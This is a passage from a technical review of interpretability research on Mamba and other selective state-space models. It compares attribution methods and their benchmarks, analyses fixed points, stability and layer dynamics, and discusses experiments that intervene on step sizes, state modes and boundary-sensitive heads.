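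One weakness of the answer key is that it partly reflects the output of the methods it is used to test. Pitorro and Treviso counted three neighbouring diagonals as correct because both models linked copied tokens to positions next to the true source as well as to the source itself. They justified this choice with heatmaps from those same methods, and nobody checked by intervention that the models used all three positions.

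The second task was translation, with Mamba models fine-tuned to translate German and French into English. Here the answer key says which source word corresponds to which English word. People made the alignments for one German set, and a separate program made the others. The alignment error rate is zero for a perfect match. These are the results for Mamba-1 with 370 million parameters:

| Method | German, human alignments | German, automatic | French, automatic |
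|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LATIM, logit version | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hidden attention | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| LATIM, vector length | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In this test, MambaLRP beats hidden attention, reversing their AUC order in the copying test. The same two researchers ran both tests, so the reversal can't be due to a difference between research teams. LATIM's simplest version still comes first, but it and the hidden attention methods had an advantage because their scores are for the best layer. MambaLRP and LATIM's logit version combine all layers into one map, and MambaLRP did better than LATIM's logit version on every dataset.

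Pitorro and Treviso also examined retrieval, mostly by inspecting maps. Mamba-2 models read a text containing one or more named numbers and had to report one of them. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the model with 370 million parameters was 100 percent accurate with one number, 57.6 percent with two and 33.1 percent with four. In one failure, the model gave 4612365 instead of 5661907. LATIM highlighted both numbers, while hidden attention also highlighted phrases such as "number for" and "mentioned".

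They called those phrases misleading, but the model might have used them to recognise the question. Changing the phrases and rerunning the model would have shown whether it did. In another retrieval task, the models had to find the three most common invented words in a passage. One word occurred 68 times, and LATIM gave its first few occurrences much higher scores than the rest. This may explain why the models count badly, but it remains a hypothesis until someone removes early and late occurrences and compares the effects.

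Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a similar retrieval test with MambaLRP, placing a passkey at eleven depths in texts of up to 2,048 tokens and checking whether the highest-scoring tokens matched it. They reported good agreement but didn't test any other method this way. A mismatch would also be ambiguous, because the explanation could be wrong or the model could have used something other than the passkey.

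### Why the rankings conflict

Explaining a classifier's logit and recovering a word alignment are different targets. Suppose a model translating a German sentence into English has just written "the United". The next word will probably be "States", and the model may predict it mainly from the English words it has already written. A faithful attribution would then give "United" a high score. But the alignment key lists only the German word for "States" as correct, so the faithful attribution would be scored as an error.

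The maps also cover different parts of the network. A single-layer map links positions within that layer, where each vector may already contain information from neighbouring tokens. MambaLRP traces a prediction back through the whole network to the input words. If a lower layer moved a token's content one position forward, a single-layer map could correctly highlight the next token while a whole-network map correctly highlighted the original one.

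Deletion tests create unnatural inputs, and the result can depend on what replaces the deleted parts. On the smaller VMamba, MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP nearly disappeared when Kakati and Puhan used blurred pixels instead of the average colour.

Settings can matter more than the choice of method. Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 on that model when its reference image was the average colour and 2.54 when it used four images of random noise. This is surprising because the test replaced pixels with the average colour, which should have favoured the matching reference. MambaLRP has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to contributions that push a convolution's output in the direction it went. On the images that Kakati and Puhan used to choose settings, MambaLRP scored 1.89 with γ at zero and 3.85 with γ at 0.25. Without that adjustment, it would have scored below Integrated Gradients with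 noise references, which scored 2.52.

Each team could therefore have favoured its own method without intending to. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose where to apply γ by comparing eight combinations on the same ImageNet deletion score they later reported. They ran SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with the settings from the original papers, and had to write their own code for hidden attention on language models. The tuning didn't decide the result on Vim-S, where even the worst of the eight combinations beat the best rival method, 4.196 to 2.676. Neither they nor Pitorro and Treviso tested the fuller hidden attention matrix, which had beaten the recurrence-only version in its developers' own deletion tests.

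For now, the evidence favours MambaLRP for explaining a classifier's decision and LATIM for tracing links between tokens in a small model. Gradient × input without repairs is a poor choice on Mamba. None of the tests measured which method best explains a long answer from a large language model.

### Comparison with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares saliency maps with eye-tracking records of where people looked in the same images. The researchers trained three types of vision model to recognise bird species, diagnose chest X-rays and identify facial expressions. They used MambaLRP to produce the saliency maps for Vision Mamba, set negative scores to zero, and measured each map's overlap with the gaze map (1 for identical maps) and its correlation with that map.

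| Images | Model accuracy | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.3% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| Faces | 97.2% | 0.36 | −0.11 |

The overlap was highest on the task where the model was least accurate. The researchers conclude that on X-rays the maps cover the right region but get the intensities wrong. However, the maps may instead be spread almost evenly over the image, since such a map would also overlap well with a broad gaze map and have almost no correlation with it.

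An attribution map can agree with human judgment without being faithful to the model. In one ImageNet photograph, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took as a sign that the model relied on it. If the model did, a map that matched human gaze would hide the error.

The researchers similarly say that resemblance to human behavior doesn't make a combination of model and method better. Their results for a vision transformer support this. Training only its final layer and class token raised the overlap on X-rays from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 81.3 to 73.8 percent. The study used only one method for Mamba, so it provides no ranking of methods for that model.

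### What a fair test would need

In a fairer test, the experimenter would train the model to depend on a known input and then confirm that it does. For example, the training data could include medical notes in which a rare code word determines the diagnosis. After training, the experimenter would swap the code word in new notes and keep the cases where the model's diagnosis changed. The model must have used the code word in those cases, so a method that ranks it near the bottom has failed. The swap is important because a model can learn to solve a task in a way its designer didn't expect.

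Some of the planted words should work through selection. For example, "ruled out" might make a layer discard the preceding diagnosis. Within a layer, MambaLRP, LATIM and hidden attention would miss that effect, while Integrated Gradients and MambaLIFT could credit the words for it. A test in which every important word supplies content wouldn't reveal this difference.

A comparison should run the same tasks on Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3, a hybrid and a transformer. LRP and ALTI both have transformer versions, so the transformer would help show whether a low score comes from the method itself or from its adaptation to SSMs. A small SSM with hand-set weights would also be useful, because the experimenter would know both which tokens matter and how the model carries each token's information.

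Each team should tune its method on one set of examples and report results on another, as Kakati and Puhan did. The comparison should also include maps that ignore the input. Trędowicz and colleagues used two for video, one random and one called "Centre". The second is useful because objects are often in the middle of the frame, so a method can score well on localisation without explaining anything.

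Finally, the experimenter should intervene inside the model. Removing what a token writes while keeping its step size tests the quantity that hidden attention, LATIM and MambaLRP are meant to measure. Changing only the step size tests the part they omit. High deletion scores can't replace these interventions. MambaLIFT had the best deletion scores in Kakati and Puhan's study, but its relevance scores poorly predicted the effects of resetting VMamba's internal mechanisms. Mabrok and Zafari's influence score could be included in the same comparison, though it has not yet been put through even a deletion test on language models.

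## Whether fixed-point analysis extends to selective models

Fixed points were the most productive of the dynamical concepts that Mabrok and Zafari want to carry over from simple recurrent networks. Selective SSMs such as Mamba also have fixed points, which are much easier to find than those in older networks. But there are far fewer of them, and they explain less.

### One resting state for each input

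Suppose a layer receives the same input at every token, so that Δ, B and x stay constant. For one state coordinate, a fixed point h* must satisfy h* = exp(ΔA) h* + ΔBx, which gives

h* = ΔBx / (1 − exp(ΔA))

Since exp(ΔA) lies strictly between 0 and 1, this equation has exactly one solution. Subtracting it from the update gives

h_t − h* = exp(ΔA) (h_{t−1} − h*)

The distance to the fixed point therefore shrinks by the same factor at every token, whatever the starting state. If the toy model received its first token at every step, its state would be 1.386, 2.079, 2.426 and so on, approaching 2.773.

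A graph of the new state against the old one shows why there is only one fixed point. Fixed points lie where the graph crosses the diagonal. Mamba's graph is a straight line because the transition doesn't depend on the old state, as Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues noted in *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025). The line's slope is below 1, so it crosses the diagonal once, whereas the curved graph of the tanh unit that stored one bit crossed it three times. *MIRA* (2026) adds that, in signal-processing terms, all the poles of a selective SSM with a frozen step size lie on the positive real axis below 1. The state can therefore decay but not rotate.

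The usual search for fixed points with zero input would return h = 0 for a Mamba recurrence, whatever the model had learned.

The formula is more useful with real tokens, because each token has its own fixed point h*_t. The update can then be written as

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + (1 − Ā_t) h*_t

At every token, the state moves part of the way towards that token's fixed point, and the step size determines how far. In the toy model, token 2's fixed point is 1.386. The state is already there after token 1, so reading token 2 does not change it. Token 3's fixed point is about 3.16, but its small step size moves the state only a tenth of the way, from 1.386 to 1.563.

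### From one layer to a stack

Layers might still produce something more complicated when they interact. In a pure Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 model that reads one repeated token, they can't, as a derivation from the bottom layer upwards shows:

1. The first block receives the same vector at every token. After four tokens, its convolution covers only copies of that vector, so Δ, B and C stop changing and the state approaches its fixed point.
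2. The block's output depends continuously on this state and on the current vector, so the output approaches a constant too.
3. The next block receives an input that approaches a constant. Its Δ, B and C therefore approach constants, and so does its state.
4. The same reasoning applies to every block above.

The repeated token alone determines all these limits. Whatever text came before it, the model ends up in the same state.

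The Jacobian of the whole stack leads to the same conclusion. It covers every layer's state and the three past inputs that each convolution stores. A layer's new state depends only on its own past and on the layers below, so the Jacobian is block-triangular and its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks. These are the decay factors of the recurrences, plus zeros from the convolutions, because each stored input drops out after three tokens. No eigenvalue is negative, complex or larger than 1, so the stack can't have saddle points or sustained oscillations on a constant input.

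The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, continuous functions between the recurrences, tokens supplied from outside the model, and no attention layers. Mamba-3 rotates its state, so it can have complex eigenvalues, but its state still spirals as it settles if its decay stays below 1.

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) uses a similar argument to prove that models such as Mamba can't recognise parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones) at arbitrary lengths. The proof takes a string made only of ones and shows, layer by layer, that the outputs converge. At finite precision, a converging output eventually stops changing, so it can't keep alternating between odd and even. The proof also covers decay factors of 1 or more, where the state can grow without limit, because the normalisation after the recurrence still makes the outputs converge.

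The result also extends to repeated phrases. The state at each position in the phrase approaches its own limit, so a pure Mamba model given the same ten tokens repeatedly eventually cycles through ten states. The input causes this cycle, which stops when the phrase stops.

*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) shows that the parity theorem holds for floating-point numbers but fails for unsigned integers, with a counterexample whose state alternates between 15 and 7. Integer arithmetic can wrap around, so with four bits, multiplying by 9 turns 15 into 7 and 7 back into 15. Mamba language models normally run in floating point, so the exception matters little for them.

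### What a single resting state rules out

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found two stable fixed points and one unstable fixed point in a conventional network under constant input. A pure Mamba stack can't have this arrangement while it reads a repeated token.

*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2025) tested the consequences for parity by training small models on strings of 8 digits and evaluating them on strings of up to 10,000. A conventional recurrent network was 100 percent accurate at all lengths. A two-layer Mamba reached 100 percent at the training length but only about 50 percent on longer strings, no better than guessing. So did S4D, a version of S4 with a diagonal transition, and a model that combined an S4D layer with a Mamba layer.

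An S4D layer can have negative or complex eigenvalues, so its state doesn't have to settle when the input is a string of ones. Khavari and colleagues therefore needed other strings, such as 01 repeated many times, to prove that the combined model fails too. They concluded that a single layer needs both negative (or complex) eigenvalues and a transition that depends on the token.

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and Zela (2024) gave Mamba both properties by extending the range of its decay factors from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. The modified model learned parity. A factor of −1 flips the state's sign at every 1 in the input, so the state never settles. The single resting state therefore results from how Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 compute their transitions, and other SSMs need not have one.

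A model can also use its state before it settles. In another experiment by Khavari and colleagues, a signal switched on for 10 steps and then off for a random 20 to 40 steps, and the model had to predict when it would switch off. Mamba succeeded, but the researchers couldn't explain how. The state's approach to the fixed point may work as a clock. With a decay of 0.9, the distance to the fixed point falls to 35 percent of its starting value after ten steps, and a later layer could respond to that level. If so, a list of fixed points would not reveal the computation.

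### Holding a value with small steps

The settling argument doesn't limit how long settling takes, and settling can take more repetitions of a token than real text contains. With A = −1, the distance to the fixed point halves every 0.693/Δ tokens, which is 6.6 tokens at a step size Δ of 0.105 and 693 tokens at 0.001. At the smaller step size, the state needs about 4,600 repetitions of a token to cover 99 percent of the distance to the fixed point, and every state is nearly fixed over a few hundred tokens.

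A selective model can use this to store information. Neutral tokens with a step size near zero barely change the state, while informative tokens do change it. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) calls a long run of such neutral tokens a "preserve corridor". A corridor of 500 tokens, each with a step size of 0.001, keeps 61 percent of a stored value, but a single token with a step size of 5 would leave less than 1 percent.

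Horbatko also argues that this memory fails when the average step size between two tokens stays above some positive constant, because the influence of the earlier token then shrinks exponentially with distance. This can happen when relevant and irrelevant tokens are too similar for the layer to ignore only the irrelevant ones. Attention has a different weakness, dilution, in which many similar tokens share the weight and each one's influence shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their number.

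Sarrof and colleagues used a task called flip-flop to test this kind of storage. Each string contains instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a bit. After "read", the model must repeat the bit that followed the last "write". In their theoretical solution, the decay factor is 0 when the model must store a new bit and 1 otherwise. Mamba can only approach these values, but a one-layer Mamba learned the task with almost no errors, even with longer gaps than in training.

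Small steps can also let a layer keep a running total. If a token has a small Δ but a large B, the layer adds ΔBx to the state and erases very little. Sarrof and colleagues prove that SSMs can count this way when the decay factor is exactly 1. Their trained Mamba learned several counting tasks on strings of up to 50 characters but generalised to longer strings less well than transformers did. One likely reason is that a count, unlike a stored bit, can grow without limit.

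This resembles the line attractor that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in sentiment networks, but without its quick correction of errors. In a Mamba-2 head, a small step size preserves errors as well as useful content. In Mamba-1, the coordinates that decay fastest could remove some errors, but their decay also slows when the step size shrinks.

Rounding could turn slow decay into exact storage. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−Δ) rounds to exactly 1 when Δ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the layer also wrote nothing to the state, every state would be a fixed point. This would require an extremely small step size, so ordinary storage in Mamba probably depends on slow decay.

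### Feedback and attention

A model that generates text reads its own output, so its state helps determine the next input. The derivation omits this feedback, which can create several attractors. Suppose the toy model generates the word "up" when its state is positive and "down" when it is negative, then reads the word back as an input of 1 or −1 with a step size of 0.693. Starting from 0.1, the state climbs to 1.386 and the model generates "up" forever. Starting from −0.1, it falls to −1.386 and the model generates "down" forever. The feedback loop therefore has two fixed points, although the layer has only one for each word.

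A fixed-point analysis of generation has to include the rule that picks the next word. If the model samples each word from its predicted probabilities, the same state can lead to different later states, so the analysis also has to account for how probable each one is.

The argument can fail for hybrid models even without feedback, because an attention layer's stored keys and values don't decay. *B'MOJO* (2024) contrasts this "eidetic" memory with the "fading" memory of an SSM. An early token whose attention score is 10 higher than the repeated token's gets about 22,000 times the weight of each repetition, so it would keep more than half of the attention until the repeated token had occurred about 22,000 times.

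Attention over a sliding window doesn't cause this problem, because the layer has no access to the earlier text once the repeated token fills the window. B'MOJO represents such attention as a system with a finite memory of its inputs, much like a long convolution, so the stack still settles.

### What the Lyapunov theorem establishes

Real text rarely repeats a token for long, so a result for changing inputs is more relevant. Halloran and colleagues use the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. For a Mamba layer, it equals the long-run average of the step size times A for the coordinate that decays most slowly. Since A is negative and step sizes are positive, the exponent can't be positive, and small differences in the state can't grow exponentially. For the toy model's three tokens, the average step size is 0.497, so each token shrinks a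 difference in the state to e^(−0.497), or about 61 percent, of its previous size on average.

They derived this result to find out whether Mamba tolerates mixed precision, which saves time and memory by doing part of the arithmetic with fewer digits. They compared accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at full and reduced precision. The numbers are average differences in percentage points:

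| Models | 16-bit format FP16 | 16-bit format BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pythia, before fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Mamba, after fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, after fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenELM, after fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.33 |

After fine-tuning, Mamba was more stable than the two transformers, Pythia and OpenELM, and was the only one of the three with no difference above one percentage point. These differences are measured against a version of each model trained entirely at full precision, and some of them come from a less resource-intensive fine-tuning method used along with mixed precision.

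These results are useful to people who train Mamba models but are weak evidence about the recurrence. Pythia, a transformer with no recurrence, was about as stable as Mamba before fine-tuning. The largest models had 2.8 billion parameters, and models of that size and age tend to score close to chance on MMLU, so their accuracy could stay the same even if their internal states changed considerably.

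The theorem's proof considers only one difference in the state of one layer, while reduced precision introduces a new error at every token. With a decay of 0.999, a constant error added at every token can build up to 1,000 times its size without any exponential growth.

The proof also doesn't cover the connections between layers, which are the off-diagonal terms in the stack's Jacobian. These can cause temporary growth even when every eigenvalue is below 1. Suppose two layers each have a decay of 0.9, and the upper one adds 5 times the lower one's previous state:

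a_t = 0.9 a_{t−1}

b_t = 0.9 b_{t−1} + 5 a_{t−1}

If a changes by 1, b changes by 5n × 0.9^(n−1) after n tokens. This change peaks at about 19 after nine or ten tokens and falls to 0.015 after 100. The long-run exponent is negative, but it poorly predicts what happens over a prompt of twenty tokens. A model with 64 layers has many more ways to produce such growth, so the theorem doesn't contradict the large activations and gradients observed in whole networks.

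### Stability as a loss of energy

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, use energy to analyze stability. They assign an energy to each state, for example ½Qh² for a single coordinate, and call a system passive if this energy never rises by more than the input supplies. If the system also steadily loses energy, and the energy is a reasonable measure of the state's size, the initial state fades exponentially, whatever sequence of tokens sets the model's terms. They also give conditions under which the size of the inputs limits the size of the state.

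Decay alone doesn't make a layer passive. In a single continuous-time coordinate with h′ = −h + Bu and y = Ch, the input supplies energy at the rate uy = Chu, and the stored energy ½Qh² changes at the rate −Qh² + QBhu. The second rate never exceeds the first, whatever the input, only if QB = C. One value of Q can therefore work for all tokens only if C/B is the same at every token, and nothing in Mamba's design ensures this. A direct path from input to output relaxes the requirement but doesn't remove it.

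Zubić and Scaramuzza prove a property they call "irreversible forgetting" under the strong assumption that a single energy function works for all tokens. Once a direction of the state carries no energy, no later token can make it affect the output, so an analyst could ignore that direction for the rest of the text. Zubić and Scaramuzza don't claim that ordinary Mamba models satisfy this assumption.

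Training with a penalty for violations brought a forecasting model that uses Mamba for long-range patterns closer to meeting the condition. Across seven datasets with four forecasting distances each, the penalty cut violations by about 92 percent in all 28 cases and raised the forecasting error by less than 0.018 percent. When the inputs were disturbed, the Mamba part of the penalised model did better on internal measures of stability, but the forecasts were no more accurate. The result applies to the recurrence, not the normalisation and residual connections around it, and gives little evidence about language models.

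### Dynamics across layers

Some studies of "Mamba dynamics" treat depth as time and track how a token's vector changes from layer to layer, while the Lyapunov theorem concerns how a state changes from token to token. Movahedi and colleagues also use "fixed point" in a sense that involves depth, applying a layer repeatedly to the same text until its states stop changing. A result about one of these processes doesn't establish the same result for another. For example, token vectors could grow from layer to layer in a model whose layers all forget earlier tokens.

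Vo and colleagues found three possible outcomes in their idealised one-dimensional model, in which all layers share the same weights. The outcome depends on μ, the product of the weights that produce the read and write terms:

- If μ is negative, all tokens shrink towards zero, at a rate of about 1/√t at depth t.
- If μ is positive and every token starts on the side that makes its step size small, all tokens grow slowly, at a logarithmic rate under an additional condition.
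- If μ is positive and at least one token starts on the other side, some token becomes infinite at a finite depth.

To test whether μ matters in practice, they trained language models in which the corresponding matrix had only negative, mixed or only positive eigenvalues. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 17.28, 16.82 and 16.66 respectively. The order fits their prediction that shrinking tokens do harm, but the differences are small for a theory in which all tokens vanish. In a separate test, reordering an image model's patches by a learned importance score raised its ImageNet accuracy from 81.90 to 82.02 percent.

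The idealised model leaves out normalisation, which prevents this kind of growth in practice. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) includes it by keeping every token's vector at length 1. It proves that, from almost all starting positions, every later token moves exponentially fast towards the first token's vector or its exact opposite. The proof requires a symmetric matrix in place of μ, and all channels must share the same decay and step size. In the basic version, the weights are also the same at every depth, and the first token doesn't move.

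Nguyen and colleagues then examined the hidden attention matrices of Falcon-Mamba-7B. In early layers the weights were fairly spread out, but with depth they became increasingly concentrated on the first token. In transformers, researchers call such a token an attention sink. Nguyen and colleagues present this result as the first observation of a sink in an SSM and as confirmation of their theory.

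The theory doesn't fully explain the attention sink on the first token. If all tokens had the same vector, they would also have the same step size Δ. The hidden attention weight from token l to token j would then be proportional to exp(−aΔ(l − j)), where a is the decay rate, so the nearest token would get the most weight and the first token the least. A sink on the first token therefore needs another cause, such as an unusually strong write at that token followed by small step sizes.

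A large weight also doesn't prove that the model relies on the first token. In the 2025 knockout study, Falcon-Mamba did not rely heavily on the first token to recall facts. The two results are compatible if that token gets a lot of weight but contributes little to the answer. Blocking it in the layers with the strongest sinks would test this.

### Which tools carry over

For a Mamba recurrence, a formula replaces both the search for fixed points and the linearisation around them. Nearly all the work is in studying how changing inputs alter the behaviour, which Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe as the next step.

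Linearisation is still useful if it follows the path the model takes through a real text. Within one layer, it requires no approximation once the token-dependent terms are known. For a whole stack, the Jacobian shows how a small change in one word spreads upwards, including any temporary growth. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's analysis of modifiers such as "not" is therefore possible in Mamba too.

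The mechanism would have to differ from the GRU's, because what a word adds to a Mamba layer's state doesn't depend on the state already there. "Not" can change what "bad" adds only through the short convolution, which carries information at most three tokens forward, or through lower layers. If "not" changes what a word five words later adds, the change must therefore come from a lower layer.

Time scales also apply to selective models, where they are easier to obtain. In Mamba, a coordinate's memory time is 1/(|A|Δ), which is 1.4 tokens at the toy model's first step size and 9.5 at its third. Because the memory time changes with every token, the sum of the step sizes is still a better measure of what the model retains over a whole passage.

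Switching models fit best of all. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) writes a selective SSM as

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t)

so each token selects one linear map from a collection. Analysts of older networks had to approximate such a collection. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), for example, trains a second network to choose the points around which to linearise the first. In a Mamba layer, the weights and the current input already supply the exact map.

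An exact description of a selective model can still be too large to serve as an explanation. In the first layer of Mamba-1, the convolution makes the state-update map depend on the last four tokens, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. To make the description readable, an analyst would have to sort the maps into a few groups, such as those that hold the state, add to it or replace it.

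## Whether step sizes and state modes predict the effect of interventions

A selective model has too many state-update maps to read individually, so a dynamical explanation must summarize them with a few quantities. The step size Δ is the obvious candidate because it sets both how much a layer forgets and how much it takes in. Other candidates are state modes, decay rates and Mamba-3's rotation angles. Researchers can measure all of these in a trained model, but a quantity explains the model's behavior only if changing it changes that behavior as predicted.

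### Reading Δ without changing it

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) call the step size Δ a "directly observable" signal of each channel's sensitivity, whereas a transformer spreads its selectivity over many attention heads. They trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily data for 50 large American companies and asked whether its internal values distinguished rising, falling and sideways markets. An earlier version of the study reported an F1 score of 1.00 and described one layer as a crisis detector because of its step sizes.

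The perfect score came from leaked information. The variables that defined the market labels overlapped with the model's inputs, and the model was also trained to predict the labels. Roy and colleagues removed three overlapping inputs, dropped the label-prediction task, and used only companies that belonged to the index at the time. F1 fell to 0.398, below the 0.435 of a simple regression on the raw inputs and only slightly above the 0.364 of an untrained Mamba. On labels that did not overlap with the inputs, the score was close to chance.

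The step sizes also had little relation to market conditions. In the first layer, Δ averaged 0.725 in falling markets and 0.718 in rising ones, and the differences in the other layers were about as small. A detector that treated jumps in Δ as market turning points was right 2.4 percent of the time at its best setting, compared with 2.1 percent by chance. Roy and colleagues withdrew their earlier claims about specialised layers.

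Their study is a good warning against over-interpreting Δ, but it is weak evidence that Δ is uninformative in general. The trained model predicted returns no better than a constant guess, so its step sizes may have had little to respond to. The researchers also never changed Δ to test the effect.

### An exact account of the state modes

State modes allow a much more precise prediction. In Mamba-1 the transition is diagonal, so the modes of a channel never mix inside the recurrence. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, uses this to split a channel's output into one term per mode:

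y_t = Σ_i m_{t,i} + f_t, with m_{t,i} = g_t C_{t,i} h_{t,i}

Here g_t is the gate, h_{t,i} is the state of mode i, and f_t is the contribution of the direct path. Removing a set of modes D removes their terms from the sum. The squared error that this causes over a passage is

error = Σ_{i∈D} Σ_{j∈D} G_ij, with G_ij = Σ_t m_{t,i} m_{t,j}

The table G records how large each mode's contribution is and how far the modes reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose that over two tokens one mode contributes 1 and 1, and another contributes −1 and −0.5. Removing only the first gives an error of 2, and removing only the second gives an error of 1.25. Removing both gives an error of 2 + 1.25 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.25, because their contributions mostly cancel. Scoring each mode separately would miss this. For a channel with 16 modes, 136 numbers give the exact error for all 65,536 possible sets of removed modes.

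On the Mamba-1 models, the reconstructed layer output matched the real one to within a relative error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Bhattacharya removed modes in running layers in 4,464 configurations, and the error differed from the prediction by a median of about one part in a million. Since the formula is an algebraic identity, this agreement mainly confirms that the code is correct. The formula predicts only the layer's own output. Removing modes in one layer changes the inputs to the layers above, so the effect on the next word still has to be measured experimentally. In Mamba-2, the normalisation after the gate mixes the modes, so the exact formula holds only before that step.

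### Modes that change with the text

Bhattacharya used the method to test whether a model always relies on the same modes. He ran Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Falcon-Mamba with 7 billion, and two smaller Mamba-2 models on 1,024-token passages of prose, code and technical writing. In each layer he kept half the modes, choosing them either once from other passages or separately for each passage. In the most affected layer of each model, choosing them separately produced only 44 to 57 percent as much error as choosing them once.

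Part of this advantage is automatic, because Bhattacharya made the separate choice using the same passage on which he measured the error. In all 368 layers, the leading modes differed more between types of text than within one type, which is better evidence of a real shift. The difference was modest, with typical ratios of 1.15 to 1.32 across the models. An early trial gave 1.28, below the target of 1.5 that he had set in advance.

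The same caveat applies to the effect on the whole model's predictions. When Bhattacharya removed half the modes, the 130-million-parameter model's perplexity rose from 12.38 to 14.16 under the fixed choice but fell to 11.84 when he chose the modes from the scored passage. Falcon-Mamba's perplexity rose from 4.48 to 4.82 under the fixed choice and fell to 4.44 under the other. In the second case, both models benefited from a selection that used the text they were scored on. When he chose modes from the first half of each passage and scored the second half, the small model gained only a quarter as much over the fixed choice and no longer beat the complete model.

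To find the cause of the shift, he reran the analysis, holding one signal at a time at its average. The table gives the error of the separate choice divided by that of the fixed choice. A value near 1 means the leading modes no longer depend on the passage.

| Signal held constant | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write term B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
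| Read term C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Holding B constant nearly eliminates the shift, while holding Δ constant hardly affects it. The architecture explains much of this difference. If a token's B is 0.9 for one mode and 0.1 for another, the layer writes nine times as much to the first, whatever the step size Δ. In Mamba-1, Δ can still change the balance between modes by making them decay at different rates. In Mamba-2, all the modes of a head decay at the same rate, so Δ can change their balance only indirectly, by changing how much of each earlier token remains.

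Δ is therefore a bad guide to which modes a model needs. When Bhattacharya kept the half of the modes that ranked highest by step-size activity, the small model's perplexity rose to 52.5, compared with 14.16 when he kept a fixed set chosen by the modes' contributions. But his experiment with constant signals measured only how the work is divided among modes inside a layer, not whether holding Δ constant changes the model's answers.

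### Changing Δ on ten tokens

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found in *Beyond State Capacity* that Δ can dramatically change the answers of two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. Their prompts named a person, listed a phone book, and then asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model could ignore the other entries and store a single number, but accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists.

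Yarden and colleagues then ran the prompt without the marker but gave the roughly ten tokens of the phone number their step sizes from the marked version. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompt. Running the marked prompt with the step sizes from the unmarked version lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. When they multiplied the same tokens' step sizes by a constant, accuracy was nearly perfect if the constant was large and very low if it was below 1.

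The two-way swap is the best causal evidence for Δ in any of these studies, because it uses values that the model computes and changes nothing else directly. It doesn't show whether the gain came from writing the number more strongly or from erasing more of the earlier entries, both of which should help on this task.

The study also shows how Δ can explain a failure. Without the marker, it took nearly ten layers before a probe could reliably detect from a token's vector that the token belonged to the right entry. This information took several more layers to appear in the step sizes. But swapping step sizes helped most in the early and middle layers, some of which come before that point. The model fails partly because those layers set how much to store before the information needed to set it well is available. In this case, a small Δ on a relevant token accurately indicates what went wrong,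 but it doesn't mean that the token was irrelevant.

### Boundary tokens and the heads that respond to them

In many Mamba layers, Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, call this the state sink, after the attention sink in transformers. They tested whether the parts of the model that show this pattern have the function it suggests.

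In a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads, about 5 percent of the total, had step sizes that rose sharply at the beginning marker but not at other kinds of boundary. Setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the model's loss by 1.73 nats on the first eight tokens of a text and by 7.32 nats where the next token was a newline. An increase of 1 nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. Zeroing random sets of the same number of heads raised the loss much less.

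These heads may not be a circuit for handling boundaries, because removing a mostly different set did at least as much damage. Jiang and Zhang chose another 254 heads, those with the highest activation, and only 13 of them were in the original set. They also removed each set without the 13 shared heads, in case those caused the entire effect. The numbers below are increases in loss, in nats, beyond the increase from removing random heads.

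| Model and predicted tokens | Boundary heads | High-activation heads | Boundary heads, shared ones kept | High-activation heads, shared ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newline | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newline | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

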